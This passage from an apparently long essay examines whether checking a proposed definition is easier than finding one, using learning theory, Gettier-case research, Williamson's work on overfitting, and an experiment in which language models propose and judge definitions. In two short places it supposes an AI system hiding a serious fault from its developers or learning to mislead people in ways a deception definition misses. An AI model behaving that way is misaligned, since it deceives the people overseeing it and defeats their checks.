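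This gives the Judge a real advantage, though at most a factor of eight with 20 features. The computing is also easy for the Proposer, who can start with every possible condition and cross out those that some "yes" case violates. For other kinds of definition, the Proposer's computing is the hard part. Aaronson gives the example of inferring the rules of a grammar from random grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Any efficient method for finding rules that fit the sentences would also break widely used encryption systems such as RSA. Yet 300 fresh sentences are enough to test somebody else's proposed rules. If a small error rate is acceptable, this case is quite close to Sudoku.

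### When no definition fits perfectly

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) applies the P-versus-NP question to learning by asking whether it can be harder to learn a good hypothesis than to verify one that somebody else proposes. The paper finds that if some hypothesis in the family is perfect, the gap has no limit because, as explained above, the number of cases needed for learning grows with the VC dimension, while the number needed for testing doesn't.

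But an ordinary concept may not have a short definition that fits perfectly. The Judge then wants one that does nearly as well as the best available. If a proposed definition gets 15 per cent of cases wrong, she can easily measure that error rate, but she can't tell from it whether the definition is excellent or poor, because she doesn't know how well other definitions would do.

Sometimes the Proposer can supply a certificate for this too. Take definitions of "tall" that consist of a single cut-off in height. Suppose 10 per cent of the cases are people under 175 cm whom the verdicts count as tall, and another 10 per cent are people over 180 cm whom they count as not tall. A cut-off above 180 cm is wrong about everyone in the first group, and any lower cut-off is wrong about everyone in the second. So every cut-off errs on at least 10 per cent of cases. The Proposer only has to point out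 the two groups, and the Judge can estimate their sizes from a modest sample. If the proposed cut-off errs on 11 per cent, she knows that no other cut-off is more than about one percentage point better.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to definitions with d cut-offs, one for each of d groups. Learning such a definition takes a number of cases roughly proportional to d, while a Judge with the Proposer's help needs roughly √d. The Judge's guarantee is a little weaker, since she may accept a definition with up to about twice the best possible error. A follow-up, *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), gives protocols with similar advantages for several classes of Boolean functions.

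Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a family of definitions for which verifying takes about as many cases as learning, whatever the Proposer knows. Every definition in it excludes exactly half of the possible cases. The difficult situation is when all the verdicts are "yes". A definition is then wrong about every case it excludes, so the best one excludes the half that comes up least often. The Judge can't confirm that a definition is the best without learning for herself how common the cases are. Even in this tidy setting, then, whether checking is easier than learning depends on the family of definitions.

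### Errors in rare cases

The 300-case test almost always misses rare errors. If a definition errs on 1 case in 100,000, the Judge has a 0.3 per cent chance of catching an error with 300 random cases. For a 95 per cent chance, she needs about 300,000 cases, which would take five weeks of continuous work at ten seconds a case.

Whether this error rate matters depends on what the definition is for. If a company used such a definition of deception to screen a million AI conversations a day, it would misclassify about ten of them. This may be fine if the ten involve white lies, but it is much worse if the system is hiding a serious fault from its developers in them.

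Rare errors usually do matter to philosophers. A random sample of everyday beliefs would probably contain very few cases like Smith's, with the coins in his pocket. So the definition of knowledge as justified true belief might well have passed the 300-case test.

A Judge who knows which type of case to check can do much better than random sampling. Suppose all the errors fall within one recognisable type, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of all cases and has an error rate of 1 per cent. A sample of 300 cases of that type will probably include an error. But she has to think of the type first, and a Proposer who wants a bad definition to pass won't mention it.

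### Repairs made to fit the test

The calculation for 300 cases also assumes that the Proposer chose the definition without seeing them. Suppose a definition errs on 2 per cent of cases, and the Judge finds six errors in her 300. The Proposer adds six exceptions, each describing one of the failed cases in full detail. The new version passes all 300 cases, but it still errs on about 2 per cent of new ones, and its chance of passing a fresh test of 300 is about 1 in 430. A better repair would fix the general cause of the failures, but the Judge can't tell from the old cases which kind of repair she has been given.

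The obvious remedy is to use fresh cases for each version. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gives a schedule that allows for many attempts. For the i-th version, the Judge draws

(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε

new cases. With the same 1 and 5 per cent as before, this means 369 cases for the first version, 439 for the second and 993 for the tenth. The risk of accepting a bad definition halves with each version, so the total never exceeds 5 per cent. But ten versions can use up about 6,800 cases, and 2,500 would have been enough to learn a 20-feature conjunction from scratch.

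Verdicts take effort, so reusing old cases saves work. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a method for doing this safely. Such methods add noise to the answers or limit the feedback, so that each answer reveals little about the test cases. But a Judge who hands over a counterexample reveals a whole test case, which helps the Proposer a lot but spoils that case for later tests.

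In machine learning, reusing a test set has often done less damage than the theory allows. ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, has 50,000 test images, and researchers have reported hundreds of results on them. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and a similar benchmark, CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet and 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images, and little from overfitting to the old ones. One reason may be that models trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, which leaves less room for overfitting.

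I would be cautious about extending this to definitions, because a repair usually responds to one particular test case. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. When a benchmark scores several criteria at once and submitters can see the best result so far under different weightings of them, the number of test cases needed for reliable scores can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. People also judge definitions by several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness.

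### Cases unlike the test cases

Researchers tried to copy the original procedure when they built the new ImageNet test set, but the images still differed enough to lower the scores. For definitions, it is often unclear what procedure to copy. There is no list of all possible deceptions to draw from at random. A Judge could take cases from court records, chatbot transcripts or philosophy journals, and the same definition might have a different error rate on each.

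The guarantees above apply only to future cases from the same source as the test cases. Aaronson calls this the theory's most serious drawback. He says the theory describes a student who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not an Einstein who makes predictions about phenomena different in kind from anything yet observed.

The definition of "planet" shows how testing on known cases can miss a flaw. In 1990, every known planet orbited the Sun, so no sample of known bodies, however large, could have exposed a problem with making that a condition. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets around other stars, and a definition with that condition excludes all of them.

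Using a definition can also change the mix of cases. If developers penalise an AI system for whatever meets a definition of deception, the system may learn to mislead people in ways the definition does not cover. Errors that occurred in 1 in 100,000 cases when the Judge ran her test could then become common.

### A teacher who supplies counterexamples

The Judge could have someone look for counterexamples instead of sampling at random. Angluin studied an idealised version of this, in which a learner tries to identify a concept by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner describes a case and the teacher gives the verdict. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample.

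One of her examples is the concept "the first poker hand beats the second". The learner might propose "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The teacher could reply with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks. The pair of twos fits the description but loses.

For some concepts, this loop provably ends with the right answer. The best-known are those that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a fixed number of states, each symbol moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and its final state determines whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

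The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through an example. The strings consist of a's and b's, and the answer is "yes" if the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The learner starts with a one-state machine that always answers "no", and the teacher returns the counterexample "bbb". The machine treats the empty string and "b" alike, but adding "bb" to each gives "bb", which is a "no", and "bbb", which is a "yes". The two strings must therefore lead to different states, so the learner adds a state. The second machine also always answers "no", and the teacher returns "bbb" again. The learner then uses membership queries to find two more states, and the third machine is correct.

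Every counterexample means that the proposed machine treated two strings as equivalent when adding the same ending to both gives one string that should be accepted and one that should be rejected. The learner can find such a pair with membership queries, so each counterexample adds at least one state. Such pairs must also lead to different states in the smallest correct machine, so the learner can never find more states than that machine has. If it has 50 states, the learner needs at most 50 proposals.

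The counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of questions the learner needs. Suppose the concept is a single password of 20 binary digits, which a 22-state automaton can recognise. If the teacher only says whether each hypothesis is right, the learner may need 1,048,575 questions, even with membership queries. If the teacher must also give a counterexample to each wrong hypothesis, the learner can propose that no string is the password, and the teacher has to reply with the password.

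The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The concept stays the same throughout.
- Some finite automaton captures it exactly, and the learner can propose any automaton.
- The teacher gives the correct verdict on any string the learner asks about.
- The teacher accepts only a correct hypothesis, and finds a counterexample to every other one.

A teacher who has the correct automaton can quickly compare the learner's automaton with it. Nobody has a correct definition of knowledge to compare proposed ones with, so a teacher who could reliably say "yes" would already have solved the Judge's problem. Critics did find good counterexamples to definitions of knowledge, sometimes only after many years. Each counterexample to an automaton brings the learner closer to the correct one, and the number of states measures that progress. Definitions of knowledge have no such measure, and a repaired definition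 may be closer to the truth or only longer. A loop in which one language model proposes definitions and another attacks them has the same two problems.

Angluin recognised that it may be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, so she replaced those queries with the schedule of fresh random cases. The resulting definition is no longer guaranteed to be correct, but there is a high probability that it is right about most cases from the same source. Errors in rare cases can go undetected.

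## Whether the judge can recognise a correct definition

The sampling test depends on the Judge being able to say correctly, for any case, whether the concept applies. It isn't obvious how she could do this without already having the definition. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates and a visitor named Meno fail to define virtue. Socrates says he has no idea what virtue is but is willing to keep looking. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he knows nothing about its nature. He also asks, if Socrates happens to find it, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?"

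Socrates restates this as a dilemma. Nobody can inquire about what he knows, because he has no need to, or about what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for. This version is about searching, so it concerns the Proposer. It leaves out Meno's last question, which is the problem the Judge faces.

Someone who can't solve a Sudoku puzzle still knows from the rules what a solution would look like. But she can't use a rule such as "the definition must apply to all virtuous people and nobody else" to check a definition of virtue unless she can already tell who is virtuous.

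A translator's note in the text on MIT OpenCourseWare connects Meno's question with whether knowing is all or nothing. If Socrates knew nothing about virtue, he couldn't recognise a definition of it. But he may know something less than a definition, for example that a particular act was virtuous. Plato's answer was that the soul already has the knowledge and only needs to be reminded of it.

### The paradox of analysis

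If the Judge already has the knowledge, a correct definition shouldn't tell her anything new. For example, if she already knows what a brother is, she shouldn't learn anything from the analysis "to be a brother is to be a male sibling". C. H. Langford raised this problem in 1942 in a criticism of G. E. Moore, a philosopher known for analysing concepts.

1. If the analysis is correct, "brother" and "male sibling" express the same concept.
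2. So the analysis says the same thing as "to be a brother is to be a brother".
3. But "to be a brother is to be a brother" is trivial.
4. So every correct analysis is trivial, and an analysis that tells us something is incorrect.

If this argument were sound, a Judge could reject any definition from which she learned something, and the only definitions left would be useless.

Moore admitted that he couldn't solve the paradox. *Moore and the Paradox of Analysis* (2009) quotes his suggestion that both statements about brothers must be about the words as well as the concept. He couldn't say in what sense. Some philosophers have since tried to develop his idea, and *Problems for Linguistic Solutions to the Paradox of Analysis* (2001) raises difficulties for their attempts.

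Even if one of them succeeded, the Judge would still need a way to tell whether an analysis is correct. A fluent English speaker understands both "knowledge" and "justified true belief", but that understanding isn't enough for her to tell whether they apply to the same things.

### Sorting cases without a rule

People can often classify cases without being able to state the rule they follow. English speakers say "a big red balloon" and notice that "a red big balloon" sounds wrong, but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives. If a linguist proposes a rule, speakers can test it on phrases they have never heard before. If it works, they learn something, because previously they could follow the rule but not state it.

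On this view, a Judge can recognise a correct definition of knowledge because she can tell, case by case, whether someone knows something. A case verdict is a judgement on whether a concept applies to one described case. The analogy with NP requires that she can give case verdicts without having the definition, just as a Sudoku checker can apply the rules without having the solution.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives chicken-sexing as an example of this kind of skill in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024). Chicken-sexers can reliably tell on sight, without reflecting, whether a chick is male or female, and we can confirm this by waiting for the chicks to grow up. But if most people judge that Smith, in Gettier's story, doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, we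 can check their judgement only against more human judgement.

The skill can also fail on unfamiliar cases. Suppose one definition of "planet" includes bodies that drift through space without a star, and another excludes them. Ordinary speakers in 1990 had probably never considered such a body. If asked, they would have answered, but perhaps only by inventing a new rule. In that case, their answer couldn't show which definition matched the concept they already had.

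An ordinary speaker's verdicts about a technical concept can be firm but irrelevant to whether a definition of it is correct. Botanists count bananas as berries, but not strawberries. A Judge who tested their definition of "berry" against her everyday use of the word would take both fruits as counterexamples, but neither would show that the definition is wrong. She needs botanists' verdicts to test it, and botanists derive many of those from the definition itself.

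If the Judge lacks the concept altogether, Meno's question applies in full. Chess players use "zugzwang" for a position in which a player would be fine if she could pass, but every move she can make harms her. Someone who has never played chess has no verdicts of her own about which positions are zugzwang, so she has nothing to check this definition against. She can learn the concept from a chess player. But if her teacher is also the Proposer, the examples he chooses may give her a concept that matches his definition but not the way other people use the word. A Judge faces the same problem when an AI system proposes a new concept and explains it with its own examples.

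Even with a familiar concept, the Judge has to work out what the definition implies about each case before she can compare that implication with her verdict. Williamson compares applying a complicated analysis of knowledge to a lawyer applying a complicated statute. He adds that most speakers would have trouble even understanding such an analysis, let alone telling whether it matched their use of the word.

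### Do people agree about the cases?

Gettier assumed that his readers would share his verdict. *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, a 2001 study by Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, suggested that whether they did might depend on where their families came from. The researchers told American students about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years. Bob therefore believes that Jill drives an American car. He doesn't know that somebody has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car.

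About 74 per cent of the students with a Western background chose "only believes", as most philosophers would. About 43 per cent of those with an East Asian background and 39 per cent of those with a South Asian background did. If these differences were real, judges from different backgrounds could disagree about whether to accept the same definition. But the two Asian groups had only 23 students each, which gives a margin of error of around 20 percentage points.

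The differences have not held up well. Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar (2013) tested a wide range of Gettier cases and found no variation by ethnicity or gender. Hamid Seyedsayamdost (2015), and Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan (2015), repeated the original study and did not find the difference either.

For *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues then tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. In all four countries, people did not count some cases of justified true belief as knowledge. A larger study by Machery's group, covering 24 sites and 17 languages, again found the Gettier verdict to be widespread.

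Machery's group also worded the question about knowledge in two ways. One version was whether the person knows, and the other was a choice between "knows" and "feels like she knows but doesn't actually know". Participants denied knowledge more often when given the choice. A Judge could therefore find a counterexample with one wording and miss it with the other.

In the barn façade case, Goldman's verdict that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn may be unusual outside philosophy. David Colaço and colleagues (2014) gave cases of this type to members of the public, who attributed knowledge less readily than in ordinary cases but still did so on the whole. Philosophers who added a condition to stop Henry's belief from counting as knowledge may have made their definitions worse.

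### Order effects

Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg (2008) studied a version of Keith Lehrer's case in which a falling rock changes a man's brain without his knowing it, so that his beliefs about the temperature are always right. The case tests reliabilism, which says roughly that a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. Participants who first read about a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that the man knows the temperature. Those who first read about a man with a "special feeling" about a coin toss, which is clearly not knowledge, were more willing to say so.

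A Proposer who wants a definition to pass could exploit order effects by choosing which cases the Judge sees first. But Jennifer Wright (2010) found that many verdicts don't depend on order, and that people have some sense of which ones are stable. So a Judge could partly protect herself by giving less weight to verdicts she feels unsure about.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to remove the problem. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave moral cases to more than 300 professional philosophers, to other academics, and to people outside universities. Some were trolley problems, which ask whether you may kill one person to save five, for example by diverting a runaway trolley or pushing someone in front of it. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards,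 which seems worse for a Judge because endorsing a general principle is quite similar to accepting a definition.

In 2015 they reported that making participants pause to reflect didn't reduce the effect, and that philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues tested were no less susceptible to it. These experiments tested moral judgments, so they don't directly show how stable philosophers' verdicts on knowledge or causation are.

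Joshua Knobe argued in a 2021 review that the evidence as a whole suggests people's verdicts on thought experiments are stable across demographic groups and situations. Williamson reads the recent trend similarly, writing that professional philosophers' verdicts on most thought experiments match other people's fairly well in studies with proper controls, such as questions that check whether participants understood the story. This seems the better reading of the work on Gettier cases, but it leaves open whether the verdicts that nearly everyone shares are true.

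### What errors do to a correct definition

Even a fairly low rate of error is a serious problem if the Judge treats one counterexample as decisive. Suppose a definition is correct, but each verdict has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a counterexample. If the errors are independent, the definition survives 30 cases with probability

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

So she rejects a correct definition about 96 per cent of the time. Williamson calls this kind of method "error-fragile", a term he takes from Alexander and Weinberg. Epistemologists have scores of standard thought experiments, and he thinks it would be very rash to assume that the usual verdict is right in every case.

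The Judge can allow for her errors by tolerating some mismatches, but this takes many more cases. Let η be the chance that her verdict on a case is wrong in either direction, and ε the share of cases that the definition gets wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of cases on which she and the definition disagree will be about

η + (1 − 2η)ε.

If the Judge's error rate, η, is 10 per cent, she will disagree with a perfect definition on 10 per cent of cases. If a definition is wrong on 1 per cent of cases, she will disagree with it on 10.8 per cent. To tell the two apart with a 5 per cent risk of mistaking either for the other, she needs about 16,000 cases, whereas a Judge who never makes mistakes needs 300. The fallible Judge also has to know her error rate very precisely, because if it is really 10.8 per cent, she will disagree with a perfect definition as often as she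 expects to disagree with the flawed one.

Asking several people helps a lot if their errors are independent. If five judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The correct definition's chance of surviving 30 cases then rises from 4 per cent with one judge to 77 per cent with five.

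Shared bias removes this gain. If all the judges get the same 10 per cent of cases wrong, five judges are no better than one, and the definition's chance falls back to 4 per cent. If they share only half of their errors, so that they all get the same 5 per cent of cases wrong, no panel of any size can raise the chance above 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent.

A survey can't distinguish cases that everyone judges correctly from cases that everyone misjudges, because people agree about both. If Knobe is right that people mostly agree, any serious errors are probably shared rather than random, and adding more judges won't correct those.

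### Rules of thumb behind the verdicts

Williamson argues that shared errors are common enough to matter, because people's verdicts come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are reliable enough to be useful and that people often apply without noticing. In *Heuristics* (2023), the draft of his book's first chapter, he gives the example of Mary, who is in London when a man wolf-whistles at her. She steps towards him and slaps him. When asked where she was when she slapped him, people naturally answer "in London", although the story doesn't say she was still there after her step.

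Williamson calls the rule behind this answer the persistence heuristic, or "Small changes don't matter". It is almost always right about a single step, and nobody could manage without something like it. But if you apply it to every step of Mary's walk from London to Brighton, you conclude that she never left London.

The same rule causes trouble for anyone who judges a definition of "bald". Suppose the definition is "having fewer than N hairs on one's head". Whatever N is, a critic can offer a man with N − 1 hairs and a man with N as a counterexample, on the grounds that a single hair can't make the difference. But most people also judge that a man with no hairs is bald and a man with 100,000 is not. If one hair never makes a difference, we can add hairs one at a time to the first man's head until he has 100,000, and he will still be bald. These three judgments can't all be true unless we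 give up some ordinary logic, and a Judge who insists on all of them will reject every definition, including a correct one.

Williamson thinks one hair does make the difference at some point, though nobody can know where. Whether or not he is right, being more careful may not help the Judge, because she may only be applying the same heuristic more carefully.

He thinks philosophers can keep using thought experiments, because vision also depends on heuristics and still gives us plenty of knowledge along with some illusions. He recommends treating the verdicts the way scientists treat measurements, as data that are mostly right but include some errors they still have to find.

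### Definitions that fit the errors

Overfitting happens when someone adjusts a theory to match data that contain errors. Suppose a quantity y always equals x, and a scientist measures it at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. She gets every value right except at x = 2, where she records 3.

A polynomial of degree 5 passes exactly through all six points. It predicts y = −9 at x = 6 and y = −77 at x = 7. The best-fitting straight line misses all six points slightly, but it predicts 6.07 and 7.04, which are nearly right. The bad measurement also lies much further from the line than the others, so she has a reason to repeat it. With the polynomial, nothing looks wrong until the next measurement comes in. She can then fit a polynomial of degree 6 to all seven points, but it will have the same problem.

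Williamson thinks philosophers did roughly this when they kept repairing the definition of knowledge, since each version fit the known cases and then failed on new ones. He compares them to Ptolemaic astronomers, who added extra circles, called epicycles, to make their model of the planets fit each new observation. Audrey Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that moral philosophers run a similar risk.

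Williamson does not defend the original definition of knowledge as justified true belief, even though it was simple and philosophers dropped it because of a few cases. Brian Weatherson suggested a defence along roughly these lines in 2003, which Williamson takes seriously but rejects. A defender would have to identify the heuristic that misleads us about Smith, show independently that people use it, and show that it produces the verdict that Smith doesn't know. She would also have to explain why "know" still means justified true belief rather than something closer to what the heuristic detects. He knows of no promising attempt to do this.

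He also gives reasons to reject the definition that don't depend on Gettier's cases. We explain what animals and small children do by what they know, for example where others are, but whether their beliefs are justified seems irrelevant.

Another reason comes from simple formal models in which anyone who is justified in believing P is also justified in believing "P or Q". In such a model, the definition implies that Smith's justified but false belief that Jones will get the job gives him an absurd amount of knowledge. Suppose it is raining in Lima, and Smith has never thought about it. According to the definition, he still knows that Jones will get the job or it is raining in Lima, because the rain makes this true and his evidence about Jones justifies it. The same holds for any other truth he has never thought about. Williamson concedes that the assumption about "or" may be unrealistic,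 but he thinks a definition that gives such bad results in a simple model is unlikely to do better in a complicated one.

When several independent methods count against a definition, rejecting it no longer depends on one verdict that might be wrong. Williamson conjectures that overfitting has not made philosophers discard a correct analysis of knowledge, because there was none of the kind they wanted. If he is right, the Judge would have been right to reject every definition anyone offered her.

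Williamson's advice also changes what counts as passing the check. A Sudoku grid with a repeated digit is wrong, and simplicity can't make up for the error. But a Judge who follows his advice might keep a simple definition that conflicts with some of her verdicts and reject a complicated one that fits them all. She then has to decide how much misfit to accept in exchange for how much simplicity, and neither the concept nor the cases determine that.

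### Objections to Williamson

Discussing the book in a comment on *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025), a post on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, one reader accepts that speakers make mistakes but says that these usually show up as departures from competent use. If competent speakers show a robust pattern, a theory of meaning should explain it rather than blame it on a bad heuristic. This objection is strongest where the Judge is checking an analysis of how people use a word, because their use helps to determine what the word means. The commenter is less sure that it applies to verdicts in metaphysics.

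Williamson partly avoids this problem by requiring independent reasons to believe in a heuristic. The persistence heuristic does well by that standard, since people clearly use it outside philosophy and it leads to contradictions. A Judge can't dismiss an inconvenient verdict merely by saying that some heuristic must have produced it.

Other commenters saw a conflict with his earlier work, in which he held that our evidence consists of what we know, so it can't include anything false. In the new book he treats verdicts as "data", some of which are false. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, but the Judge has to work with "data" in the new sense, because she can't tell just by looking at her verdicts which of them are knowledge.

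Simplicity is also hard to measure. Kit Fine, one of the philosophers Williamson accuses of overfitting, replied in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'* (2026). Fine's theory of meaning assigns each sentence two separate sets of states, those that would make it true and those that would make it false. Williamson objects that this adds needless freedom, because someone who knows what would make "this patch is green" true can normally work out what would make it false.

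Fine answers that a relation of exclusion between states can do that for simple sentences. He regards this relation as a constant, like the speed of light, which a theorist can't adjust to fit the data. He adds that Williamson's preferred theory needs something similar, a fixed set of all possible worlds. Williamson replies in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that people in the Stone Age didn't know the speed of light, and that a theorist who doesn't know a constant's value can still vary her guesses to fit the data.

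These theories are formal, so their adjustable parts should be the easiest to count, yet two leading specialists still disagree about how to count them. Williamson himself says the number of parameters is only a rough guide. A sine wave has three parameters, one fewer than a cubic curve, but it can fit almost any data if its frequency is high enough. A Judge has even less basis for comparing two definitions written in English.

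The philosopher Daniel Greco is largely sympathetic to Williamson, but one of his examples in *Biting Bullets* suggests that the argument covers more than false verdicts. Economists and philosophers often define a person's beliefs as whatever is true in every possibility she hasn't ruled out. This definition implies that she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, which real people obviously don't.

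One repair is to add impossible "possibilities". For someone who isn't sure which numbers are prime, a roll of a die then has 12 possibilities instead of 6, including one in which it lands on 4 and 4 is prime. But the original definition predicted how she would bet after learning that the die had landed on a prime number, and with the repair the theorist has to supply that prediction. Greco thinks it is better to keep the simpler theory and accept that it doesn't fit all the data.

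The data here are correct, since people do make logical mistakes. Greco's argument is a good reason to adopt the simple definition as an explication for predicting choices, but it is no reason to think the definition is a correct analysis of belief. A Judge who wanted an analysis should still reject it.

Greco also discusses the objection that modern AI models have enormous numbers of parameters yet don't seem to overfit. Williamson's answer, as Greco reports it, is roughly that philosophers usually want understanding more than prediction, and a model with trillions of parameters doesn't provide it. This seems right about definitions. A neural network that perfectly sorted statements into deceptive and honest ones could be very useful, but nobody could read a definition of deception off its parameters.

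A commenter on Leiter's blog defends suspending judgement. He imagines a geometer who knows only Euclid's geometry and doubts one of its postulates. She doesn't have to accept Euclid's geometry just because she has no alternative, and she can reasonably stay agnostic until somebody works one out. A Judge can do the same with the simplest definition available if she has a strong verdict against it. She might be giving up a correct definition because of a false counterexample, but she can return to it later if she hasn't treated the counterexample as final.

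## Experiments in which language models propose, attack and judge definitions

Philosophers have proposed definitions of knowledge, attacked them and repaired them. Language models can do all three thousands of times, so researchers can count how often the attacks succeed and see whether the repairs help.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models propose, attack and judge definitions of 20 concepts. The title refers to a game that philosophy graduate students sometimes play. One player proposes a definition, another looks for a counterexample, and the first tries to repair the definition.

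### How the game works

The concepts were ten nouns, such as "friend" and "sandwich", and ten verbs, such as "lie" and "forgive". The philosopher Daniel Drucker wrote a simple starting definition for each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend".

One copy of a language model then had to describe a realistic case that the definition gets wrong. Another copy received this counterexample and revised the definition. It was instructed not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. The revised definition then went to a new critic, and so on. Each copy saw the whole history in half of the chains and only the current definition in the other half.

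In self-play, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took every step. In the mixed chains, three models from different companies took turns at random. Opus 4.5 also judged whether the counterexamples in both were valid, which gives these results:

| | Self-play | Mixed chains |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Number of chains | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds in each chain | 10 | 50 |
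| Valid counterexamples in the first round | 69% | 48% |
| Valid counterexamples late in the chain | 17–30% (rounds 6 to 10) | 9% (round 50) |
| Valid counterexamples overall | 36% | 21% |

Seeing the history made almost no difference. In self-play, 35 per cent of counterexamples were valid with it and 36 per cent without. For the mixed chains the paper gives 16.7 and 18 per cent, which can't average to the overall figure of 21 per cent, so that figure is a little uncertain.

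### Five human raters

To check the model's verdicts, the two authors and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of self-play, without knowing which round each came from. On average they accepted 32 per cent, while Opus accepted 60 per cent of the same set.

According to the paper's totals, when Opus accepted a counterexample, the human raters rejected it in 96 of 180 verdicts. When Opus rejected one, they also rejected it in 108 of 120. Opus's rejections were therefore a much better guide to what a philosopher would say than its acceptances were.

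The people also disagreed with each other. Raw agreement can mislead here, because two raters who reject most counterexamples will often agree by luck. If each rejects 80 per cent at random, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters agree on 78 per cent of cases and would agree on 68 per cent by chance, their kappa is about 0.31.

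Across the ten pairs of human raters, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. The pair with the lowest value agreed on 57 per cent of the counterexamples, and about 52 per cent agreement would be expected by chance. This is a problem for the idea that a counterexample is an easily checked certificate for "no", because trained raters often reached different verdicts on the same definition and case.

Raters sometimes disagreed about what a definition meant. One definition of "accuse" included saying that someone did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought the mother was accusing the child, as the definition implied. The fifth said the definition was ambiguous, because it could mean saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong, or saying both that they did it and that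 it was wrong.

In one of the clear cases, a definition of "neighbor" required close proximity, and a critic objected that a rural family's nearest neighbors live two miles away. All the raters and Opus rejected the objection because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

Opus agreed with the majority of the human raters at a kappa of 0.42, higher than the agreement between any two humans. This comparison somewhat favors Opus, because a majority vote evens out individual quirks. Still, Opus seems about as good as a philosopher at telling better counterexamples from worse ones, though it accepts far too many.

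### A definition of "game" and its repair

One chain began with "A game is an activity done for fun." The critic described a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. All five raters and Opus accepted this counterexample, since poker is still a game when the player is miserable.

The next critic's counterexample to the repaired definition was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the definition evidently excluded. Four of the five raters said that make-believe without rules isn't a game, so the definition correctly excluded it. The fifth thought it could plausibly be called one. Opus accepted the counterexample and claimed that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage supported it.

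The repairing model could not reject a counterexample, so it had to revise the definition, presumably to include make-believe. If the four raters were right, that made the definition worse, and a later critic could fairly object that it now includes something that isn't a game. A repair would then exclude make-believe again.

Definitions did go back and forth like this. Drucker and Mahowald used a model to break each definition into conditions and track them over the ten rounds of self-play. In the definitions of "expert", the condition that an expert understands principles came and went about four times per chain. The condition that forgiving means giving up resentment was much more stable.

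### Why valid counterexamples became rarer

In the mixed chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds. Opus rated the definitions for accuracy and conciseness on five-point scales. Its accuracy ratings rose modestly for two rounds and then levelled off, while its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 to 9 per cent over the same 50 rounds.

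Improvements in the definitions probably explain some of the early fall, because the starting definitions were crude and the first repairs fixed obvious faults, leaving less to attack. But if improvements also explained the later fall, the accuracy ratings should have kept rising.

Those ratings are weak evidence, though, because they come from Opus, which accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as people did. If Opus reports faults that aren't there, its ratings may have missed real improvements. A five-point scale could also be too coarse to show small ones.

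The critics may also have been too weak for the task. Both versions began with the same simple definitions, so the first round compares the critics fairly cleanly. Opus 4.5 found a valid counterexample 69 per cent of the time, and the mixed group only 48 per cent. Opus was also the judge and may have been too lenient with its own counterexamples, but even so it failed on nearly a third of the easiest definitions. Later critics had to apply much longer definitions correctly before they could find a fault in them.

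The critics also had to produce a counterexample whether or not they could find a valid one. Even a perfect critic's success rate would fall to zero once a definition was correct. A weak critic's rate would also fall while many errors remained, so we can't tell from the falling rate whether the definitions became correct or the critics failed to find the remaining errors.

Drucker and Mahowald also suggest that a definition may change so much between rounds that an old counterexample no longer applies. This helps explain why the repairs didn't add up to a better definition, but it does less to explain the falling rate, because each critic attacked the current version.

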